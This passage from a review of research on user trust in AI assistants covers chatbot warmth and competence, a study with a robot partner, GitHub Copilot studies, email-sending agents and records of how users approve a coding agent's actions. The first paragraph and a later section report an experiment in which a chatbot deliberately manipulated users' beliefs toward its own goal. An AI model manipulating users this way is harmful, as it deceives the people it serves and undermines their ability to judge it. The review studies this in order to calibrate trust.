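Views of AI in general also became more negative in both groups. However, before participants answered the general questions again, the researchers told them that the chatbot had been manipulating them. People may have been reacting mainly to that news rather than to the conversation. To separate the two effects, researchers could ask some participants the general questions before revealing the manipulation and others afterwards. They could also have a third group talk to an honest chatbot.

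### Warm chatbots and encouraging robots

Some experiments change how an AI behaves and compare the resulting trust. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 people, most of them young adults, talk to chatbots that ran on Google's Gemini 2.0. Prompts set two traits of each chatbot to a minimal, medium or maximal level. The traits were warmth and competence for 58 people, and two kinds of empathy for the other 57. Each person tried all nine combinations and rated their trust after every two exchanges.

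| Trait | Change in trust, minimal to medium | Change in trust, minimal to maximal |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | +1.97 | +2.31 |
| Warmth | +0.54 | +0.60 |
| Cognitive empathy (seeming to understand the user's state of mind) | +0.53 | +0.50 |
| Affective empathy (seeming to share the user's feelings) | Not significant | Not significant |

On the 7-point scale, competence affected trust almost four times as much as warmth did. Nearly all of the effect of warmth came from going from minimal to medium warmth, so a company whose chatbot is already friendly might gain little trust by making it friendlier.

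These figures compare different chatbots and don't show how anyone's trust in a single chatbot changed. Each rating may also depend partly on the other chatbots the person had tried, as with the robots in Woźniak and colleagues' experiments.

*Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Heron and Lau, 2026) reports a pilot study in which people solved a mystery with Misty, a small talking robot. They first had to identify a suspect by asking Misty yes-or-no questions, then work out from technical logs where a missing robot was. One version of Misty encouraged people, acknowledged their frustration and offered help when they seemed stuck. The other was more neutral and mostly helped only when asked. The session took about half an hour.

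On a questionnaire about the experience of working with the robot, trust among 24 people averaged 67 out of 100 with the responsive robot and 39 with the neutral one. On a second questionnaire, about the robot's performance, the averages were 77 and 59. But people did the tasks about equally well, averaging 66% accuracy with the responsive robot and 60% with the neutral one.

The study had 29 participants, but the main analysis left out five whose speech the robot mostly couldn't understand. When Heron and Lau included them, the estimated effect on each questionnaire fell by roughly half, to about 7 points, and both intervals included zero. Leaving them out could have biased the comparison if the robot's behaviour affected how well the conversation went. Assignment to the two versions also wasn't fully random, because the researchers put replacements for no-shows into whichever session was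 next.

The responsive robot was more helpful as well as kinder. It gave useful guidance in 84% of exchanges, compared with 68% for the neutral robot, and made unhelpful contributions in 2%, against 8%. Nine of the 14 people with the responsive robot identified the suspect, compared with three of the ten with the neutral robot. The difference in how many identified the suspect could be due to chance, but it is large enough that people may have trusted the responsive robot more partly because it helped them more. A cleaner test would have both robots give the same guidance and only one give encouragement.

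### Does manner help people trust the right AI?

If an AI's manner raises trust by the same amount however good the AI is, it can't help people tell good AIs from bad ones. Suppose one email agent succeeds 90% of the time and another 60%, and a user's trust in them is 0.75 and 0.65. A warmer manner adds 0.10 to both:

| Agent | Success rate | Trust without warmth | Trust with warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
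| Better agent | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Worse agent | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The user's trust in the better agent is now closer to its success rate, but their trust in the worse one is further from it. Their trust in the two agents still differs by only 0.10, when it should differ by 0.30. Warmth could improve calibration for someone who trusts every agent too little, but it would worsen it for someone who trusts them too much.

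Kadambi and colleagues' results are consistent with this example. They found no sign that the effect of warmth on trust depended on the chatbot's competence (*p* = 0.90), though the experiment may have missed a modest difference. People also rated chatbots at the maximal warmth setting 0.40 points more competent than those at the minimal setting, so they may have taken friendliness as a sign of skill. Friendliness would be a poor guide to skill here, because the researchers could change a chatbot's warmth just by editing a prompt. They didn't test whether people could tell correct answers from wrong ones.

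An AI's manner can improve calibration if it varies with how well the AI is doing. If an agent sounded unsure only when it was likely to be wrong, its user would have a reason to check the emails most likely to contain mistakes. The user would trust some emails more and others less, so researchers who looked only at average trust might conclude that the agent's manner had no effect.

The manipulation experiment shows why lower trust can be an improvement. Without warnings, people gave the chatbot a 5.02 for good intentions while it was trying to harm them, and their beliefs moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards its goal. With warnings, their beliefs moved only 3.3 points. The lower trust of people who saw warnings was better calibrated to this chatbot, but since nobody used an honest one, the experiment can't show whether warnings would help people tell an honest chatbot from a manipulative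 one.

Warnings in real use would also sometimes be wrong. Smith and colleagues based their warnings on the chatbot's record of which tactic it planned to use, which an outside company wouldn't have. When they tried using a language model to identify the tactics from the text alone, its labels hardly matched those of human judges. Warnings that appeared almost at random could lower people's trust in both honest and manipulative chatbots.

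### What would show that a session changed trust?

A convincing study would ask the same question before and after the session, include a comparison group, and ask again later. None of these five did all three:

| Study | Same question before and after? | Comparison? | Follow-up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Only from the first exchange onwards | No | No |
| Jayasiriwardene and colleagues | No | No | No |
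| Kadambi and colleagues | No, only after using each chatbot | Yes, each person tried nine chatbots | No |
| Heron and Lau | No, only afterwards | Yes, but not fully random | No |
| Smith and colleagues | Only about AI in general | Yes | No |

People can't say much about how far they trust an agent they have never seen, so researchers could show everyone a short demonstration before asking how far they would trust the agent to email a professor. They would repeat the question word for word after the session. Being asked beforehand might make people think harder about trust, so researchers could ask only half of the participants beforehand and check whether both halves give similar answers at the end.

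Researchers testing whether sliders raise trust need a comparison group that uses the same chatbot without sliders, while those testing whether using the chatbot raises trust at all need one that spends the hour on something else. In either case, the effect is the difference between the two groups' changes in trust. If trust rises from 3.5 to 3.8 in the main group and from 3.5 to 3.65 in the comparison group, the effect is 0.15 points, not 0.3.

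Comparing two groups takes more people than a simple before-and-after study. If changes in trust vary as much as they did in the personality study, researchers would need about 48 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.28 points. If half of that rise would have happened anyway, the true effect would be 0.14 points, and they would need nearly 190 people per group.

Participants may also give the answer they think the researchers want. Someone who has spent an hour adjusting a chatbot's personality can guess that its designers hope they liked it. A comparison group helps only if its members have similar reasons to be polite, so that group might get sliders that change the chatbot's colours instead of its personality. Researchers could also ask about something the session shouldn't affect, such as how far people trust satellite navigation. If those ratings rise too,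 people are probably just becoming more agreeable. Researchers could also let people stake some of their payment on the chatbot's next answer, so that overstating their trust could lose them money.

A follow-up would show whether the change lasted, but only if most participants return. Suppose trust rises to 4.2 among half of the participants and falls to 3.4 among the rest, for an average of 3.8. If everyone in the first group returns a week later but only half of the second does, the average will be about 3.9, even if nobody's trust has changed since the session. Researchers can avoid this error by comparing each returning person's rating with their earlier ones, and by reporting how much those who dropped out had trusted the agent.

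## What changes over weeks and months of use?

Over days or weeks of use, people tend to like an AI more and find it more useful, but their overall trust in it changes less. Averages also hide that some people's trust rises while others' falls. Long-term users of one coding agent let it do more without their approval, though nobody has shown that this is because they trust it more. Very little is known about how perceived control changes over the same periods.

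### One class, then ten days

*Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (Shah, Porter and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison between a short and a longer period of use. In an advanced course at the University of California, San Diego, 71 students used GitHub Copilot, an assistant that writes and explains code. About half had never used it before. The students rated six statements about Copilot at the start and end of an 80-minute class, and again after a 10-day project in which they used it to add a feature to a program of about 23,500 lines.

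After the class and again after the project, the students also said whether their trust had changed:

| | Trust rose | No change | Trust fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the class | 49.3% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| During the project | 39.4% | 23.9% | 36.6% |

Of the 35 students whose trust rose during the class, 17 said it rose again during the project and 14 said it fell. A rise during the class was therefore a poor predictor of how trust changed during the project.

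The average ratings, from 1 to 5, went up both times:

| Statement (some shortened) | Before class | After class | After project |
|---|---|---|---|
| I trust GitHub Copilot's output | 3.18 | 3.06 | 3.31 |
| Its output is as good as a highly competent person's | 2.73 | 2.86 | 3.14 |
| I know what will happen the next time I use it | 2.59 | 3.58 | 3.83 |
| I believe its output even when I'm not certain it is correct | 2.42 | 2.49 | 2.55 |
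| I have a personal preference for using it | 2.38 | 2.89 | 2.99 |
| Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot | 2.96 | 3.08 | 3.15 |
| Average of all six | 2.71 | 2.99 | 3.16 |

Nearly 60% of the rise during the class came from the third statement and another 30% from the fifth, the only two that changed significantly. Overall trust barely changed, and trust in Copilot's output fell slightly. The students mainly gained a sense that they could predict Copilot, which is arguably closer to perceived control than to trust.

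The class also included a lesson, and students worked with Copilot for only about 13 minutes. The instructor spent 10 minutes explaining how language models produce text, then demonstrated Copilot's features and pointed out some of its mistakes. That explanation could account for much of the rise in predictability. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that students may also have taken the lesson as an endorsement. Nobody used Copilot without the lesson, so the study can't separate the effect of the lesson from the effect of using Copilot.

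The six-item average rose during the project, although almost as many students reported a fall in trust (26) as a rise (28). Most of the increase came from the first three statements, which were about Copilot's output and predictability. The average for "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot", the statement closest to the question about whether trust had changed, rose by only 0.07. It would have risen by 0.03 if each student who reported a rise had moved up one point and each who reported a fall had moved down one.

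A student could easily discover that Copilot writes better code than expected but still needs watching. After the project, 54% of the students whose trust had fallen and 29% of those whose trust had risen wrote that Copilot requires a competent programmer, meaning that they had to do part of the work by hand.

The same check works less well for the class, where 35 students reported a rise in trust and 12 a fall. If each of their ratings had moved by one point, overall trust would have risen by 0.32, but it rose by only 0.12. Many students who said their trust had risen probably gave the same rating as before. A five-point scale may be too coarse to pick up small changes, or people may feel they ought to report some change after a lesson.

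The project may have lowered students' trust because it was harder than the exercise in class, rather than because they had used Copilot for longer. Shah and colleagues think this difficulty led students to see more of Copilot's failures. If so, a hard task in the first hour might have lowered trust just as much, which fits Walker and colleagues' argument that experience should be measured in distinct situations rather than hours.

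### Liking an AI more without trusting it more

*Dear Diary* (Butler, Suh and colleagues, 2024), a randomised trial at a large software company, found a similar pattern. Engineers with little or no experience of Copilot either started using it or kept working without AI for three weeks. Average agreement with "I like using AI coding tools" rose from 2.72 to 3.61, and with the view that such tools are useful from 2.93 to 3.51. Trust didn't change significantly. The Copilot group had only 35 people at the end, which was enough to detect the changes in liking and usefulness but possibly too few to detect a modest change in trust.

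Agreement with "I possess a unique set of technical skills" rose from 4.22 to 4.46 among engineers who used Copilot and from 4.23 to 4.46 among those who didn't, so Copilot probably wasn't responsible. Butler and colleagues suggest that news about AI had made engineers more certain of what it couldn't do.

A much larger study found changes within a week. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five days. Their ratings of its competence rose by 0.14 points per session, or about 0.56 points between the first day and the fifth, and their ratings of its usefulness rose at the same rate. Their willingness to take its advice rose by 0.08 points per session.

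These increases could mean only that people gave more generous ratings each time they filled in the survey. But their ratings of the appropriateness of the chatbot's responses stayed flat, which counts against this explanation. Because each day had a different topic and everyone used a chatbot, the study can't show how much of the change came from experience with the chatbot.

Akbulut and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether it mattered if the chatbot knew about its user. Some participants had a version that knew their answers to a long survey. After the first session, they were less willing to take its advice than people whose chatbot knew nothing about them, by 0.39 points. The gap shrank by about 0.05 points per session, so by the fifth day it was roughly half as big. A single-session study would have found the initial reluctance but not that it was fading. (The evidence that it faded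 is borderline, at *p* = 0.046.)

The longest of these studies is also the weakest. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 people. Daily use of AI rose from 52% of them to 96%. On scales from 1 to 8, they rated AI's reliability and the safety of their data:

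| | First survey | Second survey | Third survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 4.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Data safety | 5.9 | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| Average of the two | 5.0 | 5.25 | 4.9 |

The average hardly changed, but experience may have led people to see AI as more reliable and less safe with their data. However, some people dropped out between surveys and others joined, so the averages don't follow a fixed group. The share of women rose from 33% in the second survey to 61% in the third.

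Hümmer and colleagues didn't test whether the changes could be due to chance. If the first and third surveys are treated as separate groups, the 95% confidence interval for the rise in reliability runs from about 0 to 1.6 points. For data safety, the interval runs from a fall of 2.2 points to a rise of 0.2. Both trends are plausible but not well established.

### Getting used to an agent that sends email

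None of those studies asked people about letting an agent send something on their behalf. *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did, although its experiment lasted only two days. Ten people used an agent to invite four simulated speakers to a seminar series, so no real emails went out. Before the first session and after each of the two sessions, participants rated how comfortable they were delegating different jobs.

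Over two days in which the agent worked well, comfort with letting it draft emails rose from about 5.7 to 6.8 out of 7, and comfort with letting it draft and send them rose from about 3 to 4.3. People were still less comfortable with automatic sending than they had been with drafting at the start, and most of the gap between the two ratings remained.

How much comfort rose also depended on the kind of email. It rose strongly for first invitations, which are fairly formulaic, but not significantly for emails asking a speaker to clarify something. One participant wanted to double-check the clarification emails because the agent's rules usually didn't cover them.

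The agent changed between sessions because it turned people's edits into rules and templates for later emails. People may have become more comfortable because they knew the agent better or because it had become better at writing what they wanted. To separate these explanations, researchers could give half the participants an agent that didn't retain their edits between sessions.

Long and colleagues also had two organisers use the agent for three real events, for 4 to 12 days each. They logged the emails and collected comments. The organisers had to approve every action, so we can't tell from the logs whether someone comfortable with automatic sending in a simulation would allow it with real professors.

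### What long-term users let an agent do

Records of use cover far more people over longer periods. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users must approve each action by default but can switch to full auto-approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%.

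More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work from the user's message until the agent stops.

As people gain experience with the agent, they use auto-approval more but also interrupt more often. Anthropic explains both trends by a change in how people supervise the agent. Newcomers check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work, watch it and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic also says the gradual increase in auto-approval suggests "a steady accumulation of trust", but people who just expected fewer problems would probably interrupt less. Experienced users may therefore have changed how they supervise the agent more than how far they trust it.

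This explanation implies that people interrupt far more often in auto-approved sessions. If the growing share of such sessions caused the entire rise from 5% to 9%, and all sessions had the same number of turns, people would have to interrupt about 21% of turns in auto-approved sessions and only 1% in the others. Anthropic could check the actual rates in its records. If the difference is much smaller, something else must also be raising the interruption rate. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

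Auto-approval use is even harder to interpret because the setting is off by default. Some people may have wanted it from the first day but taken weeks to find it. Someone can also turn it on once and leave it on, so hundreds of auto-approved sessions can reflect one decision. Users approve 93% of requests when the agent does ask, so some may turn the requests off just to save clicks.

The figures could even rise without anyone changing their behaviour. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always auto-approve and the other 80 never do. If 50 of those 80 stop using the agent and all the auto-approvers stay, the share of users who auto-approve rises from 20% to 40%. This could easily happen if sceptical users are more likely to leave. The people with 750 sessions are certainly unusual, because they must have averaged about five sessions a day or more. The data cover only accounts opened after 19 September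 2025, and Anthropic published the results five months later.

Following the same accounts over time would show how much of the increase comes from people changing their habits, but not why they changed them. Nobody asked these users how much they trusted Claude Code or how much control they felt over it, so the data are evidence about reliance only.

A one-time survey can't show whether using an assistant raises trust or trust leads people to use it more. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (Bouyzourn and Birch, 2025), students who used ChatGPT more than once a week rated their trust in it at 3.43 out of 5, compared with 2.85 for those who used it less. In interviews, one student said their trust had grown as they checked ChatGPT's answers, while another had lost trust after looking up references that didn't exist.

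People can also keep using an AI for months without trusting it. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, visits and interviews. One woman's chatbot repeatedly promised her a presentation for investors, then, ten hours before the meeting, failed to produce it. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her so much in other ways. A medical student whose chatbot had invented a figure in some investment advice said, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place".

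The researchers conclude that whether people keep using AI often depends more on feeling more capable than on the errors they encounter. But they recruited only daily users. People put off by errors may have already stopped using AI every day, so the study can't show how often errors drive people away.

### Does the feeling of control change?

No study seems to have measured how much control the same people feel they have over an AI agent across weeks or months. The closest evidence is about related feelings. Shah and colleagues' students became more confident that they could predict Copilot, mostly during the class. Long and colleagues' participants became more comfortable giving up some control over email, but that doesn't show how much control they felt they had left.

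Beacock and colleagues found that most people felt AI had increased their "agency", but they used the word to mean a general ability to act in the world, explicitly not a direct feeling of control over the technology. For example, a parent who had used AI to learn about autism services said they no longer felt "out of control", but they were talking about finding help for their son, not about controlling the chatbot. Over months, someone could feel more in charge of their life but less able to direct the AI they depend on, and their answer to a question about "control" might reflect either feeling.

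*Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) comes closer to studying control over the AI itself. People chatted for a month with a companion called Day, and the researchers then interviewed them while revealing in stages how it worked. They asked who seemed to be steering the conversation and how people's views changed once they could see the chatbot's strategies. Steering a conversation is different from being able to stop an agent from sending an email, but the staged interview would suit agents too. Researchers could ask long-term users how much control they feel, show them a log of everything the agent has done, and ask again.

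### What long studies have to handle

Dropout affects every long study, though not equally. In *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026), doctors rated an AI assistant each day for five days. The number who answered fell from 27 to 12, while the average rating for time saved hardly changed (4.26 to 4.33). The standard deviation of the ratings fell from 1.02 to 0.65, as it would if some of the least satisfied doctors had stopped answering. The ten doctors who answered every day showed no significant change, but ten is too few to tell us much about the rest.

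In Akbulut and colleagues' study, 108 of the 1,107 people who finished the first session later dropped out. Even if the dropouts' ratings of the chatbot's competence had fallen by a full point over the week, the average rise among everyone would still have been about 0.4 points instead of 0.56. Dropout is therefore unlikely to explain the main result.

Of the 228 people in Butler and colleagues' initial survey, 106 completed the study and followed its instructions. About a quarter of the engineers who were supposed to use Copilot never used any AI tool, and about a quarter of those who were supposed to avoid AI tried it anyway. The researchers had balanced the two groups by gender, but after exclusions, women made up 10 of the 35 people in one group and 3 of the 29 in the other. The exclusions may also have made the groups differ in less visible ways. For example, if the engineers who never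 tried Copilot were the most sceptical, leaving them out would make the average opinion among the remaining users more favourable.

Novelty can inflate early ratings. *When Workout Buddies Are Virtual* (2026), a six-month trial of AI exercise companions, notes that curiosity about new health technology can fade quickly. The trial includes three months after the support ended, to see whether any change in exercise lasted. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) cites earlier research recommending at least four weeks to detect changes that don't follow a straight line. By that standard, even three weeks is short, and a five-day study may end before the novelty fades.

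Two measurements can't show such a curve, however far apart they are. In Hümmer and colleagues' study, reliability ratings rose between the first two surveys and then levelled off. From the first two surveys alone, a researcher might have expected the ratings to keep rising.

People who know that researchers will read the logs may also behave differently. They might, for example, check an agent's emails more carefully than usual. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) warn about this in *Long-term Measurements* and note that people willing to join a long study may be unlike those who aren't. Company records such as Anthropic's mostly avoid these problems because people are using the agent for their own work, but the records don't include ratings. Combining records with ratings would help, for example by asking a random sample of users one question about trust and one about control every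 few weeks.

Simulating long-term use is quicker than observing it. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), people read records of an imaginary week with an agent and rate their trust after days 2, 4 and 7. The agent always gets the right result, but in some versions it repeatedly acts when it should have asked first. This isolates the effect of not asking, which was the problem in the case of the email to the professor. However, participants read about the week in a few minutes, and their own reputations are not at stake, so the method can show how people judge a pattern of behaviour, but probably not how they get used to it.

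**The AI itself may change** during a study. Anthropic reports that its staff intervened 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have learned to use the agent better, or it may have needed less help. The company also found that Claude Code's longest stretches of work grew steadily across several model releases, and argues that better models alone would have caused sudden jumps. But people may take weeks to find out what a new model can do, which would smooth out the jumps.

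Researchers can prevent some changes in an AI's behaviour during a study by running their own AI. *How AI Companionship Develops* did this with a bot that people used for four weeks. The bot's behaviour could still change because it drew on each person's earlier conversations. A fixed model also becomes less like the products people use elsewhere, and participants may start comparing it with newer ones.

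Another solution is to let the model change but have people start at different times. Suppose one group starts using an email agent in January and another in March, after the company has replaced its model. Everyone rates their trust from 1 to 7 after their first session, and the January group rates it again in March:

| | Trust in January | Trust in March |
|---|---|---|
| Started in January | 4.0 | 4.8 |
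| Started in March | | 4.5 |

The January group's trust rose by 0.8 points. But the March newcomers started 0.5 points higher than the January group had, perhaps because the new model is better or because they had read good things about it. That leaves about 0.3 points for the effect of two months' experience. This estimate is right only if the two groups are otherwise alike and experienced users react to the new model as newcomers do. Some experienced users might trust it less at first because they had learned what the old one would do.
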